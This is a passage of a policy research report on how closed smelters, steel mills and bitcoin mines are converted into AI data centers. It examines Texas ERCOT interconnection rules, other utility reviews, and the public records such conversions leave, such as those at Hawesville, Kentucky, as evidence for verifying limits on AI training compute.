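| Mid-2027, on trend | 2.5 million | 1,650 MW | Smelters making over about 1 million tonnes a year |

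Hawesville could host a 2026-scale training run by itself but would supply only about 30% of the computing for a 2027-scale run. Quartz reports that its first power is due in late 2027. Training runs will have grown further by then, though more efficient chips will also be available. Galaxy's mine and the steel mill could contribute to a 2026-scale run only if the developer linked them to other sites. On their own, they are better suited to training smaller models, running experiments, or serving models to customers. Epoch AI's best guess is that companies will mostly keep each large run in one data center for the next two years, but it is not at all sure of this.

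No single American smelter has a large enough connection for the 2027 run. Hosting it at one American site would require new lines, new power plants or both, which produce the usual signs of new load. For example, Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana will draw over 2.5 GW in its first stage, and Grid Status found that the local utility plans new high-voltage substations, a new transmission line and a 2,262 MW gas plant to support it. The largest smelters abroad, such as Aluminium Bahrain, already draw enough power, so it is worth finding out how large China's largest plants are.

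A smaller site can also do the same training run more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but training usually achieves much less, and a third of that rate is a fair assumption. The average American mining site, refitted with Blackwell-class chips, would need about five months to repeat the Grok 4 run, and Hawesville about three and a half weeks.

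Treaty designers may care about runs far below the frontier. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposed agreements that would set a hard limit on computing speed, one at 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 H100s) and the other at 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s). With Blackwell-class chips, a site would need about 66 MW to reach the higher limit and less than 7 MW to reach the lower one. The average mining site could exceed either limit, and Hawesville could exceed the lower one more than seventyfold.

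## When reusing a grid connection triggers a utility review

A new owner can use a site's old megawatts only if the utility agrees to deliver them, and sometimes the utility has to review the change first. A review may leave a record that outsiders can find. A conversion can prompt one in four ways:

- The site wants more megawatts than before.
- It installs different electrical equipment, which may react differently when something goes wrong on the grid.
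- A new company takes over and needs a new contract.
- The new use puts the site in a different rate class, meaning a group of customers who pay the same prices on the same terms.

Many of grid operators' rules for the AI boom depend on the number of megawatts involved, because the operators mainly worry about running short of lines and power plants. A smelter or bitcoin mine that becomes an AI data center of the same size changes its equipment, probably its contract and perhaps its rate class, but it needs no extra power.

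### The size test in Texas

Texas is a good example because its rules are public and a bitcoin miner there has published how ERCOT applied them to its sites.

Until March 2022, each Texas transmission company studied large customers in its own way. ERCOT then began an interim central process because many customers wanted to connect at short notice. According to ERCOT, the process covered any new load or load increase of 75 MW or more due within two years. The threshold was 20 MW for loads next to a power plant. In December 2025 ERCOT replaced the process with permanent rules, which dropped the two-year limit and the 20 MW threshold. The permanent rules also cover an existing large load that moves or adds a connection to a different circuit.

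A 300 MW bitcoin mine that replaces its machines with AI servers, keeps drawing 300 MW and stays on the same circuit passes all of these tests, so its owner doesn't need to file a request. A working smelter that switched to AI at the same size would probably pass too, though that depends on whether ERCOT treats it as the same load after the switch.

Adding less than 75 MW also stays below the size threshold for review. An extra 74 MW could power Blackwell-class chips equivalent to about 110,000 H100s, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The threshold made sense for protecting transmission lines, but a treaty limiting AI training might need a much lower one.

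The study requirement is less clear for a plant that has already closed. It applies to a change that "increases the aggregate peak Demand of the Facility by 75 MW or more". If a smelter drew 400 MW until 2022 and almost nothing since, a 400 MW data center would not exceed the smelter's old peak but would add almost 400 MW to last year's. ERCOT's planning rules don't specify which peak to use, or whether a new owner running a different business on the site counts as a "new Large Load". ERCOT defines a large load by its site and its demand, which favors treating the data center as the old load, but a utility that had since promised the capacity to another customer would surely argue the opposite.

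### Senate Bill 6 and Batch Zero

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 in response to rapid growth in the number of large electricity customers. The law ordered the state's utility commission to write standards for connecting these customers, and it requires the commission's approval before a new large load can share a connection with an existing power plant. One version of the bill also required large customers to contribute to the cost of their connections.

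The commission published a draft of its main rule in March 2026. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026) describes it as imposing substantial financial and disclosure obligations on new loads of 75 MW or more. ERCOT's planning rules for July 2026 already require new interconnection agreements to comply with it.

Senate Bill 6 also requires some large loads to cut consumption when ERCOT orders it. According to Compute Law Blog (2026), an unsigned legal newsletter, the requirement applies to those that connect on or after January 1, 2026. That wording is open to dispute for converted sites. If a data center starts up in 2027 behind a substation energized in 1970, its owner could argue that it connected in 1970 and is exempt.

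Transmission companies were still studying projects one at a time, and a new project could force them to redo the study for its neighbor. On June 18, 2026, the commission approved ERCOT's *Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026), which replaces the individual studies with a single, one-time study of the whole Texas grid. ERCOT has to submit its final report by June 2027.

In Batch Zero, ERCOT sorts large loads into two groups. It treats "base load" as a fixed part of the grid and doesn't study its demand again. It examines "studied load" to decide how much power each project can have and when. The planning rules list seven ways to qualify as base load (ERCOT, 2026), and two depend only on when the site first received power. One covers loads energized before March 25, 2022, and the other covers those energized between then and July 10, 2026. Neither sets a condition on how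 the customer uses the electricity.

A project without power has to prove much more to qualify. Under one of the other routes, its developer must have valid studies and control of the land, have ordered all equipment that takes 18 months or longer to arrive, and have given notice to start building the connection. The developer must also post financial security for any grid upgrades the project needs and attest that it is the end user or has signed one for at least five years. Projects that fall short can enter as studied load if they have some approved studies and post $50,000 per megawatt, but they can't plan on first power before January 1, 2028. Projects that missed the July 2026 deadlines have to wait for a later study process.

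Batch Zero therefore makes old connections more valuable. A developer with 300 MW already flowing can start refitting immediately, while one who requests a new 300 MW may have to wait until 2028 and receive less than that. *ERCOT Approves Implementing New "Batch Zero Process" for Large Load Interconnections* (Wilson, Forbush and Grostefon, 2026) reports that many studied loads will get much less guaranteed power than they want. They can use more if they agree to cut back whenever ERCOT's dispatch system instructs them to. The paper adds that the study places no new obligations on existing loads.

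The rules also affect how much power an old site keeps. For a load energized before March 2022, ERCOT uses the peak demand from its annual survey for the 2026 regional transmission plan or, if there is none, the figure in its grid models. A working bitcoin mine is presumably listed at close to its full demand. But if a plant closed in 2023 and its utility has since reported a demand of 5 MW, ERCOT might protect only 5 MW, leaving the developer with the wires but without the allocation to use them fully. This is my reading of the modeling rule, not a published ERCOT decision.

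### Changing the equipment

The size test doesn't depend on what equipment a customer plugs in, but the equipment matters to ERCOT's engineers because it affects ride-through, the ability of a load to stay connected during a brief voltage disturbance. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) argue that data centers and cryptocurrency mines may drop off the grid during shallow voltage dips that traditional large loads mostly ride through. If many drop off at once, the grid's frequency can become unstable. ERCOT therefore has a reason to learn about a conversion even if it adds no megawatts.

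One way ERCOT can learn of a change in equipment is through the customer's dynamic load model, a computer description of how the site's equipment responds when voltage or frequency changes. If changes to a large load's facilities make its model invalid, the customer must notify its utility and supply a new model, which the utility passes to ERCOT. Replacing potlines with AI servers would surely qualify. For projects still seeking a connection, ERCOT's example of a material change is a data center that becomes a hydrogen electrolyzer, roughly the same switch in reverse. It is less clear whether replacing mining machines with AI servers would qualify, since both are computers behind power electronics.

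The duty covers only a model that the customer "previously provided", and a smelter that connected decades ago may never have supplied one. Before the July 2026 rewrite, when a project's equipment changed substantially from what the transmission company had studied, the company had to decide whether a new stability study was necessary and explain its decision to ERCOT in writing. The rewrite dropped that requirement but kept the duty to send ERCOT new data, which ERCOT can still act on.

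On June 23, 2025, ERCOT also announced a survey of data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more, including those already running. According to ERCOT's *Large Electronic Load (LEL) Interim Voltage Ride Through Assessment and Energization Request* (2025), existing customers had until August 31 to fill in a technical questionnaire with their utility and update their models. ERCOT then simulated ordinary faults on nearby lines to see whether each site would stay connected. If a site would disconnect and endanger the grid, ERCOT could limit its consumption under some conditions. New customers had to supply the same information before they could switch on.

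This survey is better than the interconnection queue for finding conversions, because it reached sites that had made no request. But it covered only one point in time, and it put miners and AI data centers in the same category. A mine that answered in August 2025 and switched to AI in 2026 was on ERCOT's list both before and after the switch. A smelter wouldn't have received the questionnaire, because it was neither a data center nor a mine.

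The third tool is a binding ride-through standard for "Large Computational Loads," which the commission approved on July 9, 2026, effective August 1, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). When the voltage dips and recovers, a site must generally return to 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds. A site that fails must investigate the cause, report it to ERCOT within 90 days of being asked, and then submit and carry out a plan to fix it.

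Computing loads that were running by November 14, 2025 are exempt, as are some that had reached late stages of development by then. They lose the exemption if they later grow by 75 MW or more. This treats the two kinds of conversion differently:

- A bitcoin mine that was running in November 2025 and becomes an AI data center of the same size seems to stay exempt. The rule treats growth as the change that ends an exemption, and the mine hasn't grown.
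- A smelter that becomes a data center seems to get no exemption, because the exemption protects computing loads that were operating on that date, and the smelter wasn't one.

A smelter conversion would therefore have to meet an engineering standard that never applied to the old plant, and ERCOT could enforce it only if it knew about the computers. The bitcoin mine conversion could go ahead without a new check.

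Industry contested the standard. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, proposed applying it to all large loads, which would have made the type of equipment irrelevant. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, which represents big factories and plants, argued that ERCOT has no authority to impose standards on retail customers. Others objected that the rule was retroactive. ERCOT rejected both legal arguments in April, and the commission later approved the rule. The industrial group was still filing to intervene the day before the vote. If a court agreed with the group, Texas would lose its clearest rule that depends on the type of equipment.

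### How ERCOT classified one miner's sites

Core Scientific is a bitcoin mining company that now builds AI data centers. The company's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors dated September 10, reports that ERCOT's approvals for its three Texas sites under Batch Zero were still conditional.

| Site | Megawatts | ERCOT's treatment | New Batch Zero study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, existing | 297 | Base load, energized before March 25, 2022 | No |
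| Denton, additional | 74 | Already included in ERCOT's 2025 regional transmission plan | No |
| Pecos, existing | 300 | Base load, energized between March 2022 and July 2026 | No |
| Pecos, additional | 300 | Studied load | Yes |
| Hunt, planned | 431 | Base load, because earlier studies were complete | No, the studies came first |

Pecos is the most useful case. In April 2026, Core Scientific (2026) announced that it had begun turning the campus into an AI data center, while the existing 300 MW was still powering bitcoin machines. By September, ERCOT had conditionally accepted those 300 MW as existing load, even though the company had publicly announced the change of use.

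That is good evidence that a Texas bitcoin mine keeps its power when it converts to AI at the same size. It's weaker evidence that ERCOT considered and approved the conversion. The classification depends on when the load first received power, so ERCOT may never have needed to ask what the load would become. The evidence also comes from Core Scientific, which has an interest in telling investors that its power is secure.

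The other 300 MW at Pecos has to go through the study. At $50,000 per megawatt, the security for it would be $15 million, and Core Scientific reports that it has posted the required collateral. The company won't know how much power it gets, or how fast, until Batch Zero ends. It wants to expand Pecos to about 1.5 GW, so it still needs around 900 MW beyond what the September notice covers. Each further expansion would create new-load signals that the first 300 MW did not.

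The additional 74 MW at Denton is one megawatt below the threshold for a study. Core Scientific attributes its exemption from the study to the regional plan and doesn't mention the threshold, so the number may be a coincidence. The size could still matter for ride-through, because adding 74 MW leaves Denton's ride-through exemption in place, while adding 300 MW at Pecos would apparently end that site's exemption, if it has one.

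Hunt is a new site and has left all the usual traces, including interconnection studies, collateral, equipment orders and construction. Of the 1,402 MW in the notice, 597 MW were already flowing to existing sites and needed no new study. An observer who looked only at Batch Zero's studied loads would find 300 MW of the total.

### New customers and new rates outside Texas

In some places, the change of customer matters more than the change in megawatts. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydropower in the Pacific Northwest, used to supply many of the region's aluminum smelters directly. The Northwest Power Act of 1980 bars Bonneville from selling directly to new industrial customers, so a data center can't take over a smelter's contract and would have to buy from a local utility instead.

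The same act applies a far stricter size test than Texas does. A "new large single load" is a load that increases a utility's power needs by 10 average megawatts or more within twelve months, unless the utility had committed to serve it before September 1979. Ten average megawatts is the energy that a steady 10 MW load uses. Bonneville charges a separate, usually higher, rate for power that serves such a load.

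The definition covers loads at existing facilities as well as new ones, so old sites aren't exempt. When Bonneville decides whether two loads belong to the same facility, it considers factors such as who operates them and what they produce. Converting a smelter to a data center would change both. The review affects the price of electricity but doesn't stop the data center from using the old wires, and a company that can afford AI chips may be willing to pay more.

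The New York Power Authority, a state agency, allocates low-cost power to named businesses in return for commitments on jobs and investment. Its trustees vote on these allocations in public meetings, so a data center that wanted a factory's allocation would have to make its case publicly, and it would have trouble doing so on jobs. *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026) reports that the data center at Hawesville, Kentucky, is expected to provide only a fraction of the jobs that officials had hoped a new smelter would bring. But a new owner could instead buy market power over the same connection, and then the trustees would have no allocation to vote on.

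In Kentucky, a regulated utility must file any special contract with the state's Public Service Commission, and very large customers usually have special contracts because standard rates don't suit them. The commission reviewed the arrangement when the Hawesville smelter switched to market-priced electricity in 2013. TeraWulf bought the site with a live substation, so it may need little new transmission equipment, but it still needs a power contract, which must be filed with the commission. The utility can ask the commission to keep prices confidential, but the existence of a contract for hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide.

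Rate classes may catch more conversions than any of these. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026) calls the new large-load tariffs the most potent legal tool for protecting utilities and their customers from the cost of failed projects. These tariffs typically make large customers pay for a minimum amount of power whether they use it or not. Some apply by size alone, while others apply by use, such as the tariff for new data centers above 25 MW that the utility AEP Ohio introduced in 2025. Tariffs based on use are more helpful for finding conversions because the utility has to decide whether a customer is a data center before billing it. Whether a former factory or bitcoin mine counts as "new" depends on the wording of each tariff, and a mine may already have been in the same class.

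By the summer of 2026, no federal rule had settled when reusing a grid connection triggers a utility review. Utility Dive reports that in June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found most grid operators' rules for large loads insufficient and told them to write their own, based on regional needs. Regions may therefore treat the same conversion differently.

### Reviews that the public cannot see

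Even a thorough review may be useless to an outsider because ERCOT treats the customer information it receives under its large-load rules as protected. Developers who seek new power must disclose whether they are pursuing a similar project elsewhere in Texas, what backup generators they plan and how quickly they expect to grow. The disclosures about similar projects should help ERCOT remove duplicate requests, but utilities may share them only with ERCOT and the state commission.

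The public knows how ERCOT classified Denton and Pecos because Core Scientific is listed on a stock exchange and wanted investors to know. A private company with the same sites could have received the same letters and published nothing, and a state-owned company might have reason to keep them secret.

The table shows how the rules would probably apply to different kinds of reuse.

| Reuse | New study of grid capacity? | Who would know anyway | What outsiders could find |
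|---|---|---|---|
| Working Texas mine, same megawatts | No | The utility, and ERCOT from its 2025 survey | Company announcements |
| Working Texas mine that adds 75 MW or more | Yes, for the addition | The utility and ERCOT | The addition, within ERCOT's published totals |
| Working Texas smelter or steel mill, same megawatts | Probably not | The utility, and ERCOT through ride-through rules | Little from the grid operator |
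| Closed Texas plant | Unsettled | The utility | Depends on whether it needs a study |
| Hawesville | Not necessarily | The utility and the state commission | The contract filing and company reports |
| Former Bonneville smelter | Depends on the local utility | Bonneville and the local utility | Possibly a change of rate |

"Would know" means different things in different rows. ERCOT would know that a former bitcoin mine is a large computing load, because it already was one, but might not know that the computers now train AI. For a former smelter, the presence of any computing load would be new information.

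A treaty inspector looking for large electricity customers in Texas could start with ERCOT's list of base loads, which should include every site that was drawing 75 MW or more by July 2026. But neither the list nor the 75 MW threshold was designed to show which sites have changed their use since then.

The biggest uncertainty is how ERCOT treats closed plants. If it uses a plant's old peak as the baseline, a developer could bring back hundreds of megawatts without a capacity study. If it uses recent demand, the same project would join the queue like any data center built on farmland and leave the same new-load signals. A published decision on one closed plant would largely settle the question for Texas, as would a planning rule that defines the baseline peak for existing facilities.

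## What conversions of smelters, mills and factories left on record

Century Aluminum stopped making metal at its smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, in 2022. In August 2026, state regulators approved a contract that gives an AI data center there as many megawatts as the smelter had. Texas has yet to rule on a closed plant. Developers are trying similar conversions at other closed smelters, steelworks and factories, with mixed results. How much of the old power supply they can get seems to depend mostly on how long the plant has been closed and whether the utility held the capacity in the meantime.

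### Hawesville, Kentucky

Century expected to restart the smelter within nine to twelve months of closing it, according to Ritenbaugh in *Alcoa courts data center industry*. In WKU Public Radio's *Data center developer purchases former western Kentucky aluminum smelter*, the head of the county's industrial foundation says talks about a restart continued until a few months before the sale. An outsider watching the idle plant in 2025 couldn't have known whether it would make aluminum again or become a data center, and the owner may not have known either.

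The utility kept the supply ready the whole time. Big Rivers Electric Corporation's *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026), filed with regulators in April, states that the cooperative still operated and maintained 482 MW of transmission capacity for the site. The cooperative badly wanted a customer, having lost about $40 million in transmission revenue since 2022 by TeraWulf's estimate.

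The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2009) had already given the same figure for Century's load, about 482 MW, with a 98% load factor, meaning its average draw was 98% of the peak. Hawesville would then have averaged about 472 MW, well above the 400 to 428 MW that its tonnage suggests. Most of the gap between 482 MW and the tonnage estimate was therefore electricity the plant used rather than spare capacity. The commission also gave 368 MW for a second smelter, then owned by Alcan and now Century's Sebree plant, compared with about 350 MW estimated from tonnage.

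The site has hardly changed in grid records. The new contract delivers power at the point where the site meets five existing 161-kilovolt circuits. The regional grid operator, MISO, calls that point "BREC.Century", after the old owner, and its category is unchanged under the contract. Checking MISO's list of delivery points for new entries would therefore not reveal the conversion.

TeraWulf is replacing almost everything on its side of that point. It is demolishing the smelter, and Seattle DJC's *Fluor to build $4B data campus* reports that the construction company Fluor will put up three data center buildings. TeraWulf expects to spend $3.5 to $4 billion on buildings and site infrastructure, and Anthropic about $10 billion on computers. Century sold the old site, including its connection, for a minority stake in the project and $200 million in cash, about 1.5% of their combined spending.

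### Other smelters

Alcoa, the largest American aluminum producer, wants to sell ten closed or curtailed sites, partly to data center developers. Ritenbaugh reports that the sales are part of a plan to raise $500 million to $1 billion. Chief executive Bill Oplinger expected the first site to become a data center and its sale to close by the end of June 2026, with two more that might follow quickly. Observers can use the plan to choose sites to watch before any buyer appears.

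One of the sites is Massena East, in upstate New York. In Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (April 17, 2026), Oplinger says that Alcoa was close to selling it to NYDIG, a bitcoin mining company rather than an AI company, and that the deal should be done by the middle of the year. Bloomberg Law describes the sites as dormant, but a mining company called Coinmint moved into Massena East in 2018, so a smelter that its owner considers dormant can still have a tenant drawing a lot of power.

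The gap was much longer at the former Eastalco smelter in Frederick County, Maryland, which Alcoa shut at the end of 2005. The smelter could make about 195,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, which takes about 310 MW. In 2021 a developer called Quantum Loophole bought about 2,100 acres there, hoping to attract data centers that would together use more than a gigawatt. The land was still industrial, but the developer had to arrange far more power than the smelter had needed.

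Aligned Data Centers, the project's first big tenant, asked Maryland's utility commission to let it install 168 diesel backup generators, 504 MW in all, without the full review that state law then required. In 2023 the commission approved fewer than half of them, and Aligned pulled out. The next year the legislature exempted backup generators from that review. The dispute made the number, size and purpose of the generators public before anyone had installed them.

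Rockdale, Texas, has gone from aluminum smelting to bitcoin mining to AI. Alcoa stopped smelting there in 2008, when the plant could make about 267,000 tonnes a year, which would draw roughly 430 MW by the usual formula. A lignite power station next to it closed in early 2018. The two closures left a grid connection built for both a large generator and a large customer. Whinstone leased land from Alcoa and built a bitcoin mine, which Riot Platforms bought in 2021 and expanded to about 700 MW.

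In January 2026 Riot announced that it had bought the land under the mine for $96 million and leased 25 MW of computing capacity there to the chip company AMD, with options that could take the total to 200 MW. Riot is refitting space it already had, so the first 25 MW, less than 4% of the mine's capacity, need no new grid connection. A change like this would be the hardest kind to see in power data. Riot made it public because it is a listed company and an AI lease is good news for its share price.

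### Steel mills

Developers have so far used former steelworks more for their land than for their power supply. U.S. Steel's Fairless Works, in Falls Township, Pennsylvania, stopped making steel in 1991, and a developer later turned most of the property into an industrial park. In June 2025 Amazon named the site as one of two locations for a data center program worth at least $20 billion. Amazon hasn't published the site's power use.

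The Ravenscraig steelworks near Motherwell, Scotland, closed in 1992. In 2025 the developer Apatura proposed a 550 MW AI data center on part of the site. After 33 years, the steelworks' power supply is almost certainly no longer available, so the project needs a new grid connection.

Both plants made iron in blast furnaces, which get most of their energy from coke. Neither conversion is an example of the more worrying case, in which an arc-furnace mill's power supply goes directly to AI chips. Amazon and Apatura chose cleared industrial land where a large building would not stand out, and they have to obtain the power separately.

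### Where the old connection was too small or already gone

The AI company xAI moved faster than any of these. ServerNews' *TeraWulf превратит в ИИ ЦОД бывший алюминиевый завод в Кентукки*, a Russian trade report about Hawesville, cites xAI as a precedent because buying a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, let the company set up its Colossus supercomputer very quickly. The report adds that old factories have floors strong enough for heavy AI racks.

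The factory had a grid connection, but an appliance plant uses far less power than a smelter. When xAI announced the project in June 2024, the city utility had about 8 MW available at the site and planned to raise that to 50 MW. Colossus began with 100,000 H100s, which need roughly 156 MW from the grid. xAI made up the shortfall with trailer-mounted natural gas turbines.

The turbines made the site much easier to detect than the factory did. In early 2025 xAI applied to the county health department for a permit covering 15 of them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law group that opposed the turbines, then paid for flights over the site. Photographs taken that spring showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 MW, and thermal images showed heat coming from at least 33. The mayor had said only 15 were running. The county granted the permit for 15 that July.

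The law group took a side in the dispute, but anyone can count turbines in a photograph, and hot exhaust is good evidence that a turbine is running. The images are weaker evidence that outside observers could find an unknown site, because the campaigners knew the address and flew directly over it. They also measured turbines, which a site with a smelter's grid connection wouldn't need.

The Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky enriched uranium for the US government. At its height it could draw about 3 GW, more than almost any other electricity customer in the country. It shut in 2013. The Associated Press reported in July 2026, in a story carried by WTOP, that the Department of Energy had chosen the investment firm Brookfield to build a 1.8 GW AI campus there. The power company NextEra is to supply 2 GW of new gas generation, 2.6 GW of batteries and transmission upgrades. The department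 expects construction to finish in 2031.

Paducah once had more than enough power, but the generators that supplied it found other customers or closed after 2013, and the site now needs a gas plant that would be the largest in Kentucky. Hawesville avoided this partly because it is smaller and partly because Big Rivers can buy power for it on the regional market. Paducah's new plant will need permits, a gas supply and a power contract that state regulators must approve, all of which are new-load signals.

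| Site | Old use ended | New project | What the developer keeps | What it has to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville, Kentucky | 2022 | 482 MW AI campus | Grid circuits, substation, zoning | Buildings, cooling, backup power |
| Massena East, New York | 2014 | Sale to a bitcoin miner under negotiation in April 2026 | Smelter site and connection | Not announced |
| Eastalco, Maryland | 2005 | Over 1 GW planned | Land | Buildings, generators, most of the power |
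| Rockdale, Texas | 2008 | 700 MW bitcoin mine, with 25 MW leased for AI | Grid connection, then the mine's buildings | Mining halls, then an AI refit |
| Fairless Works, Pennsylvania | 1991 | Amazon campus, size unpublished | Land | Nearly everything |
| Ravenscraig, Scotland | 1992 | 550 MW proposed | Land | Nearly everything |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Early 2020s | Colossus, initially 100,000 H100s | Building, small connection | Turbines, larger grid supply, cooling |
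| Paducah, Kentucky | 2013 | 1.8 GW AI campus | Federal land | 2 GW of gas plants, batteries, line upgrades |

### What a developer cannot reuse

Even at Hawesville, a data center can use the inherited power supply only up to the edge of the old substation, because the smelter's electrical equipment beyond that point does a job that no data center needs.

A potline's cells sit in series, so the same current flows through all of them and their voltages add up. A line of 110 cells at 4.3 volts each would need about 470 volts and, at 170,000 amperes, would draw about 80 MW. Five such lines would draw 400 MW, not counting the plant's fans, casting furnaces and anode ovens. Each line's rectifiers convert alternating current to direct current and hold it steady through the whole circuit.

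Servers need the opposite of what a potline rectifier supplies. Thousands of racks are connected in parallel, each at the same voltage but drawing its own varying current, and operators must be able to switch off any one without disturbing the rest. Racks today usually take alternating current at a few hundred volts and convert it internally to direct current at about 50 volts. Nvidia has announced designs that would supply racks with 800-volt direct current, but even those need closely controlled voltage and protection on every branch, and a potline rectifier provides neither.

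The transformers that feed the rectifiers are just as specialized. They turn high-voltage power into a few hundred volts at very high currents, while a data center needs power at thousands of volts so that ordinary cables can carry it between buildings. The developer therefore buys new transformers and switchgear, the breakers and switches that divide the supply among the halls. Large transformers can take two years or more to arrive, so existing power at a site saves less time than it might seem.

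Smelters also lack the kind of backup system that data centers have. A smelter can usually go a few hours without power before the metal starts to freeze in the cells, and owners don't buy generators for the whole potline load. Data center operators typically want batteries that take over immediately and generators that start soon after. If TeraWulf covered all 482 MW with 3 MW diesel generators, it would need about 160, close to the 168 that Aligned wanted in Maryland.

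Smelters lose most of their waste heat through the cell walls and out of the roof, a method that doesn't work for computers in sealed racks. For Hawesville, TeraWulf describes a closed loop of fluid that carries heat to outdoor coolers with large fans. It says that this system takes no water from the Ohio River, whereas the smelter used 550,000 gallons a day. Yet the state has approved the transfer of a water authorization for the site, at or below the smelter's old limit. An observer who read only the water records could easily mistake the new user for another heavy industry.

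Some conversions reuse the old plant's cooling. Google bought a closed paper mill in Hamina, Finland, in 2009 and turned it into a data center that still draws cold seawater through the mill's tunnel. The site has no cooling towers, which would mislead an observer who expected every data center to have them.

### The documents in order

The records from Hawesville are detailed enough to follow the conversion almost step by step. The dates below come mainly from a timeline in TeraWulf's energy plan and the regulator's case file. The first column gives the number of days from the sale on February 2, 2026.

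| Day | Step | Document or event | If the buyer and seller were private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Land sale and stated purpose | Century's notice to investors, with the sale contract attached | A deed in county records |
| 23 | First recruiting | Local hiring event, about 60 people | Only if the company wanted applicants |
| 36 | Construction | Formal kickoff with Fluor | No general duty to announce it |
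| 71 | Power contract | Big Rivers' filing | Still required |
| 154 | Tenant | Announcement of Anthropic's lease | Probably nothing |
| By 193 | Site permits | Stormwater coverage and a floodplain permit | Still required |
| 200 | Approval of the contract | Regulator's final order | Still required |
| Still to come | Backup generators | State air permit | Still required |

Century Aluminum's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) was the earliest and most revealing document. It gives the property's address, price and size (roughly 750 acres), and names the buyer, Justified DataPower LLC. It also states that an affiliate of the buyer intends to develop an AI data center there. Federal securities rules give a listed company four business days to report an important contract outside its ordinary business, and Century reported this one the same day.

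TeraWulf's own announcement that day called the property "a former industrial site" and never mentioned Century or aluminum, so an observer searching for news about smelters would have needed the seller's filing. Construction & Demolition Recycling reports that the local paper, the Hancock Clarion, described Justified DataPower as affiliated with TeraWulf, a link that the name "Justified DataPower" on a deed wouldn't have revealed.

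Outsiders therefore knew about the Hawesville conversion as soon as the site was sold, and the first power isn't due until late 2027. They took longer to learn who would use the computers. Plautz wrote in February that it was unclear which AI companies might move in, and TeraWulf announced Anthropic's 20-year lease in July.

The power contract left more public records than the sale did. Big Rivers filed it with the fees blacked out, arguing that TeraWulf might have built elsewhere if it had faced the risk of disclosure. The state attorney general's office and the commission's staff then sent written questions. By June, Big Rivers had answered that its fee would exceed $15 million a year, and TeraWulf had explained how much computing it planned. The contract commits TeraWulf to pay for 482 MW for the first six years whether or not it uses the power, which suggests it intends to fill the site.

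Niemeyer (2026), in *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*, reports that residents objected at a public hearing, many of them worried about the environment and their bills. The Kentucky Public Service Commission approved the contract anyway on August 21, in an order listed under its *Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026).

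Demolition also leaves records, though they contain little about what will be built next. The sale contract includes terms on environmental liabilities, demolition and cleanup. TeraWulf has voluntarily set up air monitoring around the demolition and planned an update on it in the local paper in August. A smelter's most distinctive waste is the spent lining of its cells, which contains cyanide and fluoride. US law classes it as hazardous, so anyone shipping it has to file a manifest. Working smelters also produce this waste whenever they reline a cell, but a large shipment from a plant that makes no metal suggests that someone is removing the potlines permanently.

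TeraWulf's construction permits cover stormwater and building in the Ohio River floodplain, and would look much the same for a warehouse. The air permit it plans to apply for should be more useful, because it would cover backup generators and fire pumps, and such permits normally list each engine and its size. At a site that keeps its old grid connection, that list may be the best public clue to the size of the computing load, although some operators back up only part of the load.

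Hawesville's conversion involved no hearing on a change of land use, because the county had already zoned the site for heavy industry. When WKU Public Radio asked whether opponents could challenge the deal, the head of the industrial foundation knew of no way to stop a private company from selling its land. A new campus on farmland often needs a rezoning vote, with public notices and opposition from neighbors, so in this respect the conversion was less visible than a new site would have been.

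The Hawesville record is weakest on equipment deliveries. Anthropic will spend about $10 billion on machines for the site but has no general duty to announce when they arrive. Among these cases, the closest thing to a delivery record is the set of aerial photographs from Memphis, which showed turbines that the permit application had left out.

Job listings appear early but are vague. When the commission's staff asked Big Rivers who would work at the data center, the utility didn't know and forwarded the question to TeraWulf, which listed 95 posts, including 40 operators, 16 relief operators, 15 maintenance technicians and only seven IT technicians. These could be jobs at any large data center, or at nearly any plant with a lot of electrical equipment. The tenant's own staff, perhaps about as many people, would probably have more revealing job titles. The smelter had about 600 workers, so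 a much smaller workforce using the same power supply would itself be a clue.

### What a private or state owner would leave

All of these conversions are public because somebody disclosed them, often to attract investors or tenants. They can't be used to estimate what fraction of conversions outsiders miss, because a conversion that everyone missed wouldn't be on the list.

Securities law produced the fastest and clearest records at Hawesville and Rockdale. It would have produced much less if both sides had been private companies, or if the buyer had been so large that a $200 million site didn't matter to its investors. At Hawesville, the public would then have had a deed in the name of an unfamiliar company and, ten weeks later, the power contract. Kentucky requires that type of utility to file such contracts regardless of who the customer is.

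But the filing happened because the site changed hands. Big Rivers says Century previously obtained its own power on the regional market through an affiliate, and that power then went to Kenergy, the retail cooperative that served the smelter. If Century had installed computers in its own smelter, it might have kept that arrangement, with no land sale and perhaps no new power contract to review. It would still have needed stormwater and air permits, and as a listed company it would probably have told its investors about such a large change.

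Planning law can provide some of the disclosure that securities law does. In Scotland, a private developer must notify the council at least 12 weeks before applying to build something as large as the Ravenscraig project, and must consult the public. This gives outsiders advance notice even if nobody involved has shareholders.

A state that owned the smelter, the land and the utility could convert the site without producing any of the documents in the table, unless its own laws required them. But the US government, which owns the Paducah site, publicly listed it among 16 possible data center locations in 2025, before it had picked a developer. WTOP reports that a lawyer for the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, still wants to make sure the Department of Energy doesn't get around the permitting process there.

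## How soon bitcoin-mine conversions became visible

More bitcoin miners than smelter owners have moved into AI, and most of those miners are listed companies that publish dated statements. Their records can therefore show the detection lag, which is the time between the first contractual or physical step of a conversion and when public sources identify the site as AI computing.

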